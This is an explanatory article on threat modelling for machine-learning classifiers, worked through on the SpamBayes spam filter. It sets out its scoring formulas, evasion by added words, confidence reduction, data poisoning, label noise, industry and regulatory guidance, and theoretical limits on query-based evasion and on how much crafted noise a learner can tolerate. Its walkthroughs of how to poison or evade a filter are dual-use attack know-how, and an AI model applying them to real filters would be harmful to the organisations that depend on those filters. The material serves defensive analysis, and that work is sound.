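# Threat models for machine-learning classifiers: evasion, lowered confidence, and noise or poison in training data

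## How a classifier can be attacked, and what a threat model records

A classifier is a program that assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. A mail filter, for example, sorts messages into spam and "ham", the spam literature's term for legitimate mail that the recipient wants. Most modern classifiers rely on machine learning. A training procedure finds statistical patterns in labeled examples, and the finished program, or model, applies them to new inputs. Some people gain when a classifier errs. A spammer earns money from messages that get through, and a dishonest bidder for a contract may profit if a rival's offer lands in the spam folder.

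A threat model is a structured account of how people might attack a particular system. It covers the assets the organisation wants to protect, the likely attackers, their routes of attack, the consequences and the planned responses. Microsoft describes threat modelling as a way to find and rank risks early enough to prepare for them. Researchers use the term more narrowly. *The security of machine learning* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2010) treats a threat model as a profile of the attackers, including their motives and capabilities. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) treats it as the set of conditions under which a defence ought to hold. A research paper's threat model can therefore be a sentence or two about what the attacker knows, and a company that copies it will have completed only one part of its own threat model.

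### Goal, access, knowledge and cost

Whichever sense a writer has in mind, the description of an attacker has to fix four things.

A threat model starts with the attacker's goal, because that goal determines which errors matter. In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues distinguish an attacker who wants the victim to see an advertisement from one who wants to keep a legitimate message from the victim. These goals can overlap. A spammer may cause a filter to block so much legitimate mail that its owner switches it off and then receives all the spam.

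Access means what the attacker can control or query. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the terminology of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, list control over the training data, the inputs to a finished model, the model itself and its source code, as well as the ability to send queries and read the answers. They also note that an attacker who can add training examples may not control their labels. Each application adds its own limits. For example, Huang, Joseph and colleagues (2011) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that the sender of an email controls its text but not its arrival time or the information that mail relays add on the way.

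An attacker's knowledge is usually described as white-box or black-box. A white-box attacker knows the model in full, including its training data and settings. A black-box attacker can at most send inputs and see outputs. "Grey-box" covers everything in between. An adaptive attack is designed with knowledge of the defence it faces, and Vassilev and colleagues treat it as part of the white-box case. Papers use these terms inconsistently, so it is better for a threat model to specify what the attacker knows.

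Researchers disagree about how much knowledge a threat model should assume the attacker has. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, which presents successful attacks on seven published defences, argues that any convincing threat model should at least assume that the attacker knows the model's architecture and training algorithm and can query the model. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026), a study of network intrusion detection, argues that real attackers in that field cannot see inside a deployed model and that its operators do not let outsiders query it. On this view, the practical danger comes from simple changes that attackers can make without seeing inside the model or querying it.

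Much of this disagreement arises because someone testing a defence wants to know whether a strong opponent can break it, while a company wants to know which opponents it has. Huang and colleagues borrow a workable rule from cryptography, that security should not rest on unrealistic expectations of secrecy. They assume that the attacker knows the learning algorithm, but allow tighter limits on knowledge of the data. That suits an open-source mail filter, since anyone can read the code but the word counts from a company's own mail are private.

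The last item is the attacker's cost. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) classes some attacks as impractical because the necessary information would cost the attacker too much, and sets others aside because there is an easier way to achieve the same goal. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* points out that making an attack take ten seconds instead of one does not make the defence more robust, so computing time is a poor measure of cost. For a spammer, lost sales may be the larger cost. Barreno and colleagues note that a disguised advertisement may sell less.

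### Training, use and retraining

SpamBayes, an open-source spam filter with more than 700,000 downloads by 2008, is a good running example because its developers published all of its arithmetic. Suppose a company runs it as Nelson and colleagues assume. One filter serves all the staff, and the company retrains it every week on everyone's incoming mail because both spam and legitimate mail change over time.

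During training, staff give the filter messages labelled "spam" or "legitimate", and it counts the words in each group. In use, it gives each new message a score and a label. According to SpamBayes' *Frequently Asked Questions* (2009), a new filter marks most mail as unsure, but it classifies most mail correctly after training on about 20 messages of each kind. From then on, users can limit training to its mistakes and the messages it marked as unsure.

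When the company retrains its filter on mail it has received, an outsider can add to the training set by sending mail. Nelson and colleagues call this the contamination assumption and argue that it holds under several retraining policies. If the company retrains on all its mail, the attacker's messages are included automatically. If staff label a training set by hand, they include the messages and correctly label them as spam. Even a company that retrains only on errors may include them if the attacker can write messages that the current filter misclassifies.

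### How SpamBayes scores a message

SpamBayes first splits a message into tokens, which are roughly words. It then works in three steps, following a design from Robinson's 2003 article *A Statistical Approach to the Spam Problem*.

The first step gives each token w a raw spam score:

P_S(w) = r_S / ( r_S + r_H ), where r_S = N_S(w) / N_S and r_H = N_H(w) / N_H

N_S and N_H are the numbers of spam and legitimate messages in the training set, and N_S(w) and N_H(w) are the numbers of those that contain the token w. The formula compares the share of spam that contains the token (r_S) with the share of legitimate mail that contains it (r_H). With 5,000 messages of each kind, a token found in 200 spam messages and 50 legitimate ones scores 0.8. Because the formula compares shares, the score doesn't depend on whether 10% or 90% of the company's incoming mail is spam. Robinson wanted this so that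 the filter would classify each message by its own characteristics.

Raw scores are unreliable for rare tokens. A word seen once, in a spam message, would score a perfect 1. The second step corrects for this by mixing the raw score with a prior guess:

f(w) = [ s / (s + N(w)) ] · x + [ N(w) / (s + N(w)) ] · P_S(w)

Here N(w) is the number of training messages that contain the token, x is the score assumed for a token never seen before, and s is the weight of that assumption. Robinson suggests starting with s = 1 and x = 0.5. The word seen once in spam then scores 0.75, and the assumed score has less influence as more training messages contain the word. A contributor to the mailing-list thread *Experimental Ham/Spam imbalance setting* observed that a very large s would pull every message towards x.

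This step also shows which tokens' scores an attacker can easily change. If a product name occurs in one legitimate message and no spam among the same 10,000 training messages, its f(w) is 0.25. Learning ten more spam messages that contain the name raises its score to 0.87. Ten more spam messages containing a common word, already present in 2,000 legitimate messages and 1,000 spam messages, would raise its score only from 0.333 to 0.335. Huang and colleagues attribute part of SpamBayes's weakness to this pattern, because a typical message contains several rare words even though any one of them seldom appears.

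The third step combines the token scores into a score for the whole message, E. SpamBayes uses at most 150 tokens, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and ignores any between 0.4 and 0.6. If n tokens remain, then

H(E) = 1 − C( −2 · Σ ln f(w) )

S(E) = 1 − C( −2 · Σ ln (1 − f(w)) )

I(E) = ( 1 + H(E) − S(E) ) / 2

where C is the cumulative chi-square distribution with 2n degrees of freedom. This is Fisher's method, a standard way to combine several statistical tests. H(E) is the probability of getting token scores whose product is this low if they were independent random draws between 0 and 1. Many words typical of legitimate mail push it towards 0. S(E) does the same job for words typical of spam. The final score I(E) runs from 0 for clearly legitimate to 1 for clearly spam.

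Two thresholds turn the score into a label. By default, SpamBayes labels a message legitimate if I(E) is at most 0.15, spam if it is above 0.9, and unsure if it falls in between, in the unsure band. Nelson and colleagues give these defaults, which match the Outlook plug-in settings of 15 and 90 in *filter settings*, Meyer's 2004 message to the project's mailing list. The lower default is 0.2 in the SpamBayes project's 2009 guide. Users can change both thresholds, so a threat model should record the values used in the actual installation.

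This example applies the formulas to invented token scores. A spam message has four tokens that score 0.95 each, and its sender adds words that score 0.05 each.

| Added words | H(E) | S(E) | I(E) | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.002 | 0.999 | spam |
| 4 | 0.082 | 0.082 | 0.50 | unsure |
| 8 | 0.002 | 0.417 | 0.29 | unsure |
| 12 | 0.000 | 0.798 | 0.10 | legitimate |

A score near 0.5 can mean that the filter has no useful evidence or that it has strong evidence on both sides. Robinson considered the second case an advantage of the method because some mail is mixed, such as a friend's message that forwards a spam email to discuss it.

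I(E) is SpamBayes's confidence score, a number for how strongly a classifier favors a label. Robinson warns that the combined figures are not real probabilities, so a score of 0.9 does not mean a 90% chance of spam. The figures rest on the assumption that words are independent, which is known to be false. The formulas don't guarantee calibration, which is the match between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right.

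### Where the attacks enter

An attacker can change a message when the filter is already in use, or change the training data beforehand. Changing a message leaves every token score as it was. Evasion means changing an input to a trained model so that the model mislabels it, as in the last row of the table. Confidence reduction means changing an input to lower the model's confidence, whether or not the label changes. The middle rows show that a spammer may reduce confidence on the way to evasion, using the same technique.

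How much a spammer gains from confidence reduction depends on how the company handles unsure mail. Some mail programs leave it in the inbox, where the spammer needs only to lower the score to 0.9 for the reader to see the advertisement. Others move it to a separate folder, which staff then have to search for mail they want. A filter that marked everything unsure would save nobody any time, and Nelson and colleagues consider too much unsure mail almost as troublesome as outright errors.

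The second route is data poisoning, in which the attacker adds or alters training examples to change what the model learns. Availability poisoning aims to make the model so inaccurate overall that it is useless, while targeted poisoning aims to change the label the model gives to a few chosen inputs. For mail filters, poisoning matters especially when the attacker wants to block legitimate messages, because an outsider normally cannot edit what a customer or a rival bidder writes but can change how the filter scores the words in it.

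Barreno and colleagues classify attacks along three axes. An attack either influences training ("causative") or does not ("exploratory"). It leads either to missed spam (an "integrity" violation) or to blocked or unusable legitimate mail (an "availability" violation). It is either targeted at particular messages or people, or indiscriminate. Together, the axes give eight classes of attack. The examples below follow those of Barreno and colleagues and of Nelson and colleagues.

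| Influences training? | Harm | Aim | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Missed spam | Targeted | Send harmless messages built from the words of one planned spam, so that the filter learns those words as legitimate |
| Yes | Missed spam | Indiscriminate | Do the same for a campaign with many variants, any of which will serve |
| Yes | Blocked mail | Targeted | Send spam that contains a competitor's company and product names, so that the filter blocks its bid |
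| Yes | Blocked mail | Indiscriminate | Send spam that contains a whole dictionary, so that ordinary mail looks like spam |
| No | Missed spam | Targeted | Reword one particular spam until it passes |
| No | Missed spam | Indiscriminate | Try changes on several campaigns and keep whatever passes |
| No | Unusable mail | Targeted | Forge one employee's address as the sender of a spam campaign, so that bounces and angry replies bury that person's real mail |
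| No | Unusable mail | Indiscriminate | Do the same to addresses across the company |

The last two rows don't fit well, because the flood of replies causes harm without the classifier mislabeling anything. Barreno and colleagues found few attacks of this class on a system's learning component, and suspect that an attacker who wants to deny service and can't influence training will find easier ways to do it.

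Barreno and colleagues' scheme has no row for confidence reduction. They analyze only two classes and group unsure messages with the mail that a user will see, although the SpamBayes filter has three labels. A company that adopts the scheme should add a separate kind of harm for attacks that push messages into the unsure band.

Huang and colleagues later added privacy violations, in which the attacker extracts confidential information from the model. They also widened "availability" to cover attacks that cause so many false positives and false negatives that the system becomes unusable. The term "availability poisoning" uses this wider meaning.

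### Two meanings of "noise"

Noise is error or irrelevant material in data. Random noise does not depend on the model, whereas an attacker chooses crafted noise for its effect on the model, though it may look random to a person. A threat model must also state which data the noise enters, and one widely available text is ambiguous about this.

*Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies* (Marshall, Parikh and colleagues, 2019), Microsoft's guidance for security reviews, describes an attacker who injects random noise "into the source data being classified" and so makes correct classification less likely "in the future". The first phrase suggests live inputs, but a lasting effect on future classifications suggests training data, and the guidance supports both readings. One passage lists the attack under poisoned training data and says that it dumbs down the model. Another lists it among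 changes to live inputs and compares it to a non-persistent denial of service, which stops when the attacker stops.

In SpamBayes, noise in a live message changes which tokens go into I(E) for that message only. Noise in the training data changes the counts used to compute f(w), which affects the score of every later message that contains the same tokens, until someone retrains the filter on clean data.

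Retraining on live traffic can turn an evasion attack into a poisoning attack, even if the attacker didn't intend it. Suppose a spammer adds ordinary business words to a message to get it past a company's filter, and the company retrains the filter at the end of the week. If the message is labeled spam in the training set, the business words get higher spam scores, and the filter becomes more likely to block legitimate mail. If it is labeled legitimate, the words in its sales pitch get lower scores, and the next spam passes more easily.

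Which of the two happens depends on who or what assigns the label. Huang and colleagues think it is hard to trick users into marking spam as legitimate, and easier to trick them into marking legitimate mail as spam. But labels don't always come from an attentive user. SpamBayes's web page for training preselects the label the filter chose and leaves the user to correct mistakes, so a hurried reviewer will confirm some of them. SpamAssassin, another open-source filter, learns from some mail automatically by default. According to Apache's *Basic Configuration* page for SpamAssassin, spam that triggers none of the filter's rules can enter the training data as legitimate mail at the default setting.

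An attacker can also exploit this loop. Huang and colleagues describe a detector of unusual network traffic that is retrained each week on the previous week's traffic, minus everything it flagged. Their attacker adds a little junk traffic in the first week and more each week after. The detector then trains on the junk it let through, so it tolerates larger amounts later. Filtering the training data with the current model did not stop the attack, because the attacker kept each increase small enough to pass. For a mail filter, the threat model records which incoming messages reach the training set, who or what labels them, and how soon the filter learns from them.

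## What official and industry guidance tells organisations to cover

Companies can use published lists of attacks on machine learning instead of working out every route of attack themselves. Microsoft, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US non-profit MITRE and the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) all publish such lists, and the European Union's AI Act names several of the same attacks.

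These documents record expert judgement about what an organisation should look for, so they are useful for catching omissions. Agreement among them is weaker evidence than it may seem, because they draw on much of the same academic research. Marshall and colleagues cite papers for most of the attacks they describe, and Vassilev and colleagues built NIST's taxonomy largely from a literature review.

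### Microsoft's questions for a security review

Microsoft still publishes its 2019 guidance, written so that security engineers and data scientists could review a design together without learning each other's field. It first tells readers to assume that attackers have compromised the training data and whoever supplies it. Marshall and colleagues, who wrote the guidance, considered data poisoning the greatest security threat in machine learning at the time, because there were no standard ways to detect or counter it and many models learned from unvetted public data. The assumption applies well to a mail filter, since anyone who can send the company a message is a data supplier.

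The four example attacks that follow are misclassification of mail in either direction, confidence reduction (especially where the stakes are high), random noise in the data being classified, and targeted poisoning.

The review questions are more useful than the examples, because a company has to look at its own system to answer them. Several are about who can contribute to the training data and how the company would notice poisoning. One is about how reviewers would attack their own data sources to harm a competitor. Another is about how they would find out about wrong outputs that nobody reports. For a mail filter, those are mostly legitimate messages that were blocked. Employees can't complain about messages they never see, so the company would have to check a sample of the spam folder.

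The guidance includes the question of whether a company can find out why its model's confidence suddenly dropped and which data caused the drop. Because of how SpamBayes calculates scores, a rise in unsure mail can come from changes in the messages or in the token scores. To tell which, the company can run last month's copy of the filter on this week's mail. If the old copy marks just as much of it unsure, the messages have changed. If the rise appears only with the current copy, the cause is the filter's training since last month.

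That test needs saved copies of the filter, and so does recovery. Marshall and colleagues ask whether the company can isolate bad training data, retrain without it, or return to an earlier version of the model. SpamBayes's token scores depend only on counts, so a company that had kept its training messages could remove the poisoned ones and recalculate the scores. If it had kept only old copies of the filter, it would lose what the filter had learned from good mail since the last clean copy.

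### The 2019 severity ratings

The same guidance rates each attack and compares it with a familiar kind of computer attack.

| Attack | Attacker's aim | Traditional parallel | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted misclassification | Make an input pass as a member of a class it does not belong to | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical |
| Source/target misclassification | Get a chosen label for a given input | Remote elevation of privilege | Critical |
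| Random misclassification | Get any label except the right one | Non-persistent denial of service | Important |
| Confidence reduction | Make the model less sure of the right label, or swamp staff with false alerts | Non-persistent denial of service | Important |
| Targeted data poisoning | Get selected examples mislabeled | Trojaned host, through which the attacker stays in the network | Critical |
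| Indiscriminate data poisoning | Ruin the quality of the data set | Authenticated denial of service against a high-value asset | Important |

Elevation of privilege means gaining powers that the system's owner did not grant. Denial of service means making a system unusable, and "authenticated" means the attacker has valid access. An attack seems to be rated Critical if the attacker chooses the result and Important if the attacker only makes the system worse. The guidance gives no calculation behind the ratings.

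The table's severity ratings are hard to apply to a spam filter. The difference between source/target and random misclassification matters when there are many classes. Making an image classifier take a cat for a fire engine is harder than making it take the cat for anything else. A filter with two classes has only one wrong label for each message, so the same mislabeled message could be Critical under one row and Important under another. SpamBayes adds a third result, unsure, but the table has a separate row for that result.

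The lower rating for indiscriminate poisoning is also debatable. A company might lose far more from a filter that blocks a third of its customers' mail than from one that blocks a single bidder's mail. The best argument for the rating is that the larger attack is easier to notice. Vassilev and colleagues write that availability poisoning usually shows up in ordinary measures of a model's performance, whereas targeted poisoning is notoriously hard to defend against. A filter that blocks one bidder's mail may be almost as accurate overall as it was before the attack.

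Microsoft now rates such flaws differently. A companion table by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), meant for staff who sort incoming security reports, describes confidence reduction under the same heading as evasion. For common vulnerability types and their severity, it refers readers to Microsoft's newer, undated *Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems*, which bases severity on what an attack lets someone do. Poisoning is Critical if the model makes decisions that affect other users, and Low if it affects only the attacker. Changing an input to fool a model is Critical if it lets the attacker steal another user's data or take privileged actions on that user's behalf without any action by the user, and Important if the user has to do something first, such as click. If the attacker can only influence the output, Microsoft treats this as a content issue and assesses it separately.

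This changes the order for a filter that serves a whole company. Poisoning is Critical whether or not it is targeted, because the filter controls what other people see. Getting an ordinary advertisement into an inbox would not meet the test for Critical or Important. There is a stronger case for rating a phishing message Important if it leads an employee to give away a password, although the filter's mistake is only one step in that attack. Microsoft uses the scheme to triage flaws in its own products, and also considers how easy a flaw is to exploit. A company can use the same method of rating by consequence, but it has to identify the consequences that apply to its own systems.

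### Where confidence reduction belongs

NIST's March 2025 taxonomy, by Vassilev and colleagues, sorts attacks on predictive models first by the attacker's objective: to disrupt the system's availability, to violate its integrity by making it produce the outputs the attacker wants, or to compromise privacy. It then sorts them by the capabilities each attack needs, but doesn't rate their severity. A company can justify ruling out an attack if the attacker lacks the capabilities it needs. For example, an outsider who can send mail but can't touch a mail filter's files has some control over the training data but none over the model's parameters.

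The taxonomy has no index or glossary entry for confidence reduction. It does mention confidence scores, but as information an attacker who can see them can use to find a successful evasion faster. Its closest definition is of an adversarial example, a modified input that causes "misclassification or misbehavior". A lowered score could perhaps count as misbehavior.

The attack can still fit the scheme if the company classifies it by the attacker's purpose. If unsure mail goes to the inbox, a spammer who lowers a message's score gets it delivered, which is an integrity violation. If an attacker instead fills a separate unsure folder so that staff find customers' orders too late, the attack harms availability. This second case fits less well, because the taxonomy's availability attacks on predictive models either poison the model or make it waste computing time and energy. None of them wastes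 the time of staff who check the model's output. Vassilev and colleagues mention a commercial phishing detector that passes uncertain cases to analysts, but they discuss it as an example of evasion.

MITRE's ATLAS, a public catalogue of the tactics and techniques that attackers use against AI systems, comes closer on this point. Its entry *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data* describes sending junk that increases the number of detections, so that analysts waste time reviewing and correcting them. This matches the flood of false alerts in the second half of the 2019 description of confidence reduction, but it does not cover a single message crafted to land in the unsure band. AICSR's summary, *MITRE ATLAS*, also lists the techniques "Evade AI Model", "Poison Training Data", "Publish Poisoned Datasets" and "Erode AI Model Integrity".

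ATLAS changes quickly. The September 2025 edition had 66 techniques and 46 sub-techniques, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). In May 2026 MITRE (2026) reported a move to monthly releases. It also reported that a project had helped add or develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques, with particular attention to large language models and AI agents. The data file for *ATLAS* (2026) has since reached version 2026.07. A threat model that cites ATLAS should give the version number so that later readers know which list the organisation checked.

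OWASP, best known for its lists of common weaknesses in web applications, has a draft *Machine Learning Security Top Ten* dated 2023. It lists input manipulation first and data poisoning second. Another entry, "model skewing", covers attackers who distort the training data, for example by sending false feedback to a model that learns from it. This entry is useful to a company whose staff correct the filter's labels. None of the ten headings mentions lowered confidence. OWASP's 2025 list for applications built on large language models also includes data and model poisoning, but most of its other entries concern problems that a word-counting filter does not have, such as malicious instructions hidden in text.

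Of these lists, only Microsoft's explicitly includes confidence reduction. A company that copied one of the others might leave it out, which would be a gap for a filter with an "unsure" folder.

### Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Unlike the voluntary guidance above, Article 15 of the EU's AI Act (Regulation 2024/1689) is binding for AI systems that the Act classes as high-risk. It requires them to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifetime. Where appropriate, their security must include measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control for poisoning of training data or pre-trained components, inputs designed to make the model err, attacks on confidentiality, and flaws in the model.

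Article 15 does not list lowered confidence. It is debatable whether an unsure verdict counts as an error, and the answer may depend on what the system does with the verdict. The article does address retraining, requiring developers of systems that keep learning in use to eliminate, or reduce as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A filter that trains on its own uncorrected labels has this kind of feedback loop.

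The European Commission gives spam filters as an example of minimal-risk AI, so Article 15 of the EU AI Act would not normally apply to them. Software that filters job applications is high-risk, even though a company might build it with similar methods. The Act as adopted in 2024 applied Article 15 to the high-risk uses it lists from August 2, 2026, and to AI in certain regulated products from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028. A company with a high-risk system should take its deadline from the regulation as amended, since many older guides give only the original dates.

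### Ranking by impact or by a score

Once a company has its list, it has to decide what to deal with first. Risk managers often rank risks by multiplying impact by likelihood. Microsoft's *Proactively identifying, assessing, and addressing risk in AI systems* (February 2026) argues that this does not work for systems on a massive scale. Something that happens once in a million interactions may happen thousands of times a day in a global service, and a severe impact is easy to dismiss when it is multiplied by a tiny probability.

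The article recommends prioritising threats by their impact and using their likelihood to decide how to respond. Rare but severe failures may call for human review and manual escalation, while frequent ones need automatic controls. Every threat should have a response plan, including the unlikely ones. The article also advises teams to identify what they want to protect, such as users' trust in the system's output, before they list attacks.

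The argument from scale is partly arithmetic. If a provider handles 5 billion messages a day, a one-in-a-million failure occurs 5,000 times a day. Assessors may overlook that failure if they multiply its impact by the probability for a single message instead of by the number of daily failures. For a company that receives 20,000 messages a day, the same failure occurs about once every 50 days, so the argument is much weaker.

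The rest of the argument also applies to small systems. A failure rate measured on ordinary mail is little guide to the failure rate under attack, because an attacker can look for a rare failure and then repeat it. An average can also be low even if it includes a loss that the company could not survive. But ranking threats by impact alone makes it hard to set priorities, because many have a severe worst case and a small security team can't treat them all as urgent.

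A full scoring method shows what happens when likelihood stays in the ranking. Shapira, Shigol and Shabtai (2025), in *FRAME*, score attacks on machine-learning systems from 0 to 10. The system's owner answers a questionnaire about the system and one chosen attacker, and the rest is automatic:

likelihood = feasibility × success rate

score = 10 × likelihood × impact

To rate feasibility, the method scores the conditions an attack needs, such as the ability to alter training data or see the model's decisions, then multiplies the scores and rescales the result to between 0 and 1. It takes success rates from published experiments on similar systems. If an attack could take place both digitally and physically, the method combines the two likelihoods. Impact is meant to rise with the number and severity of the harms, but the equation appears to be missing an initial "1 −", since as written it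 gives a more severe harm a lower score.

Suppose an evasion attack has a feasibility of 0.8, a success rate of 0.9 and an impact of 0.9. Its likelihood is 0.72 and its score is 6.5.

One of the six systems that Shapira and colleagues assessed was a commercial email classifier that looks for phishing, fraud and spam. The attacker was an outsider who could send mail and see whether it arrived. These were the five highest scores:

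| Attack | Score |
|---|---|
| Evasion by trial and error | 7.48 |
| Evasion developed on a substitute model, trained on similar data | 6.87 |
| Evasion developed on a substitute model, trained on the real training data | 6.48 |
| Reconstruction of training messages | 6.22 |
| Finding out whether a given message was in the training data | 4.47 |

No poisoning attack made the top five, although Marshall and colleagues considered poisoning the greatest threat. The omission is more striking because the description of the third attack suggests that retraining might take in mail the attacker had sent. Poisoning probably ranks lower because the scores for each condition are multiplied, and it generally needs more conditions than evasion does, including frequent retraining and weak checks on training data. If each condition scores 0.7, four of them give 0.24 and eight give 0.06. Rescaling narrows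 the gap, but an attack with many preconditions still tends to rank lower. This is reasonable when the conditions are real obstacles, but it can mislead when a single business decision, such as retraining every week on all incoming mail, satisfies several of them at once.

The classifier's owners agreed with the ranking, and three specialists in adversarial machine learning gave it 9 out of 10 for accuracy. However, they had seen the ranking before they judged it, and nobody compared it with a record of actual attacks. The underlying data also come mostly from other fields, with 56% of the publications concerning computer vision and 21% cybersecurity. The method's eleven types of impact don't include lowered confidence, so an attack on the unsure band would have to be classed as another type.

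Shapira and colleagues also account for defences incorrectly. They multiply the original score by the attack's success rate after the defence is in place, but the original score already includes a success rate, so this counts success twice. The new rate should replace the old one. In the example above, a defence that left the success rate unchanged at 0.9 would still appear to cut the score from 6.5 to 5.8.

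For a company's own filter, the simplest solution is to record impact and likelihood in separate columns, with the reasons for each. A single score would hide which of the two determined a threat's rank. With separate columns, poisoning of a shared filter stays near the top because of its impact, and the company can use the likelihood column to choose between a routine check and something more elaborate.

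### Frequency and the value of controls

None of these documents gives the rate at which attacks occur. Marshall and colleagues advise reviewers to collect news stories about attacks on similar products, but news covers only attacks that someone detected and made public. Since September 2025 MITRE has labeled each technique in ATLAS by the evidence behind it: "feasible" if it has worked in research, "demonstrated" if it has worked in an exercise or demonstration on a realistic system, and "realized" if an attacker has used it in a real incident. These labels do not show how often a company should expect an attack, and a technique may lack the "realized" label only because it is hard to detect.

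The 2019 guidance describes its recommended controls as in use at Microsoft and cites research on several of them, but it gives no figures for how much any of them reduced attacks on a working product. Against evasion, it suggests measures such as enforcing a minimum delay between queries and using classifiers that an attacker can't fool by adding innocent features. A delay does little against a spammer who can test messages on a private copy of the same open-source filter. Against poisoning, the guidance suggests checking daily for changes in the training data and removing examples that make the model worse.

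Vassilev and colleagues acknowledge that many defences rest on experiments without theoretical guarantees, that stronger attacks have defeated many of them, and that results from different papers are hard to compare because reliable benchmarks are lacking. They deliberately do not cover how an organisation should decide what to do given these limits. A company that takes a control from one of these lists should test it on its own mail before counting it as protection in its threat model.

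## What theory proves about evasion, noise and poisoning

Unlike the official lists, mathematical proofs can establish limits that hold for every attack, or every learning algorithm, of a stated kind. Each limit depends on assumptions about what the attacker knows and controls, and some of these assumptions fit a company mail filter poorly.

### The cheapest way past a filter

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) models spam filtering as a game between two players. The spammer gains a fixed amount for each spam message that gets through and loses something with every change to a message, such as sales. The filter's owner gains from correct labels and loses from wrong ones, most of all from blocking legitimate mail.

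The filter in this game is naive Bayes, which, like SpamBayes, learns from word counts and treats words as independent. It weights each word based on how much more often the word occurs in spam than in legitimate mail, adds up the weights, and labels the message spam if the total exceeds a threshold. The spammer's best strategy is to make the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the total below the threshold, or to leave the message alone if those changes cost more than a delivered message earns. If the spammer can only add words, and each costs the same, the lowest-cost method is to add the words most typical of legitimate mail until the message passes.

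The filter's owner can respond by anticipating those changes. For each incoming message, the revised filter computes which spam messages the spammer would have turned into this one, and counts their probabilities as evidence of spam. Dalvi and colleagues tested this on 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages. Ordinary naive Bayes missed 94 spam messages at first, and all 481 once the spammer could add up to 20 words. The revised filter missed 93 and blocked no legitimate mail.

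That recovery depends on strong assumptions. Each player knows the other's costs, the spammer knows the original filter's weights but doesn't know that the owner has revised it, and the training data are clean. When Dalvi and colleagues let both sides keep adapting, the word-adding game never reached a stable state. Words that worked for the spammer in one round stopped working in the next, so the spammer dropped them, and then they became useful again. A company could use such a filter against a tactic it has already seen, but should not expect it to stop a new one.

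In *Adversarial Learning*, Lowd and Meek (2005) drop the assumption that the attacker knows the filter. Their attacker has one blocked spam message and one accepted legitimate message, and can send test messages to see which get through. The filter is linear, meaning it compares a weighted sum of features with a threshold. If the features record only whether each word is present, and every change counts equally, the attacker can always find a version of the spam that gets through with at most twice the minimum number of changes.

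The method starts from the accepted message and undoes its differences from the spam one at a time, as long as the result still passes. It also tries replacing any two remaining changes with a single new one, and it stops when neither step is possible. The final message has at most twice as many changes as necessary. If a passing message existed with fewer than half as many, one of its changes would have to outweigh two of the remaining changes put together, and the method would have found that swap.

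Lowd and Meek prove that the number of test messages an attacker needs grows only polynomially with the number of features, but that number can still be large. Against filters trained on 500,000 Hotmail messages, the median ranged from about 9,000 to 261,000 test messages, depending on the filter and the word list, and the worst run took about 6.5 million. An outsider who sent one company 9,000 variants of the same message would be conspicuous and would need some way to learn which ones arrived. However, Lowd and Meek chose a method that was easy to analyse, and they note that knowledge of email can reduce the number considerably.

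The theorem does not strictly cover SpamBayes, which selects the most extreme tokens and combines two statistical tests instead of adding fixed weights. It also assumes the filter stays the same throughout the attack. Lowd and Meek leave open whether what an attacker learns about a frequently retrained filter stays useful after it is retrained.

### Random label noise lowers confidence first

Suppose staff mislabel a random share η of the training messages, regardless of what the messages contain. Let p be the true probability that a message with certain features is spam. In the training data, such a message has the label "spam" either because it is spam and kept its label, or because it is legitimate and got the wrong one. The probability of that label is therefore

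p′ = (1 − η)p + η(1 − p) = η + (1 − 2η)p

A model that learned perfectly from these labels would output p′ instead of p. If η is below 0.5, p′ rises with p and equals 0.5 exactly when p does, so a filter with a single threshold at 0.5 would label every message as before.

The scores still move towards the middle. At η = 0.1 the formula becomes p′ = 0.1 + 0.8p, so every score lies between 0.1 and 0.9. With SpamBayes's default thresholds of 0.15 and 0.9, a filter that output these probabilities would never label a message spam. It would label a message legitimate only if the true probability of spam was at most 0.0625, and it would label all other messages unsure.

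SpamBayes is less fragile because its message score combines many tokens. If half the training messages are spam, the same formula applies to each token's raw score, and a token found only in spam drops from 1 to 0.9. In the earlier example, a spam message has four tokens that score 0.95 each. Noise at 10% lowers each token's score to 0.86, but the message score falls only from 0.999 to 0.975, which is still spam. Messages with little evidence are the first to become unsure. A message with just one usable token has the same score as that token, so it would fall from 0.95 to 0.86 and become unsure.

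The result also depends on errors being equally common in both directions. If staff mislabel 10% of legitimate mail as spam but never the reverse, p′ reaches 0.5 when p is only 0.44. The filter then blocks some messages that are more likely to be legitimate than spam.

With limited data, even balanced noise causes a classifier to mislabel some messages, because it shrinks the difference between spam and legitimate mail by a factor of 1 − 2η, where η is the noise rate. To detect the difference as reliably as it would without noise, a learner needs roughly 1/(1 − 2η)² times as many examples: 1.6 times as many at 10% noise and 25 times as many at 40%. Angluin and Laird introduced this model of independent label errors and gave an upper bound on the number of examples needed to learn under it. According to *Is nasty noise actually harder than malicious noise?* (2025), many efficient algorithms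 can be adapted to reach any desired accuracy if the random noise rate is below 50% by some fixed margin.

### How much crafted noise a learner can tolerate

Errors chosen by an attacker can prevent accurate learning at far lower rates than random errors can. Kearns and Li prove in *Learning in the Presence of Malicious Errors* that no learning algorithm can guarantee an error rate below ε unless the share of bad examples is below ε/(1 + ε). For a 1% error target, the limit is 0.01/1.01, or about 0.99%.

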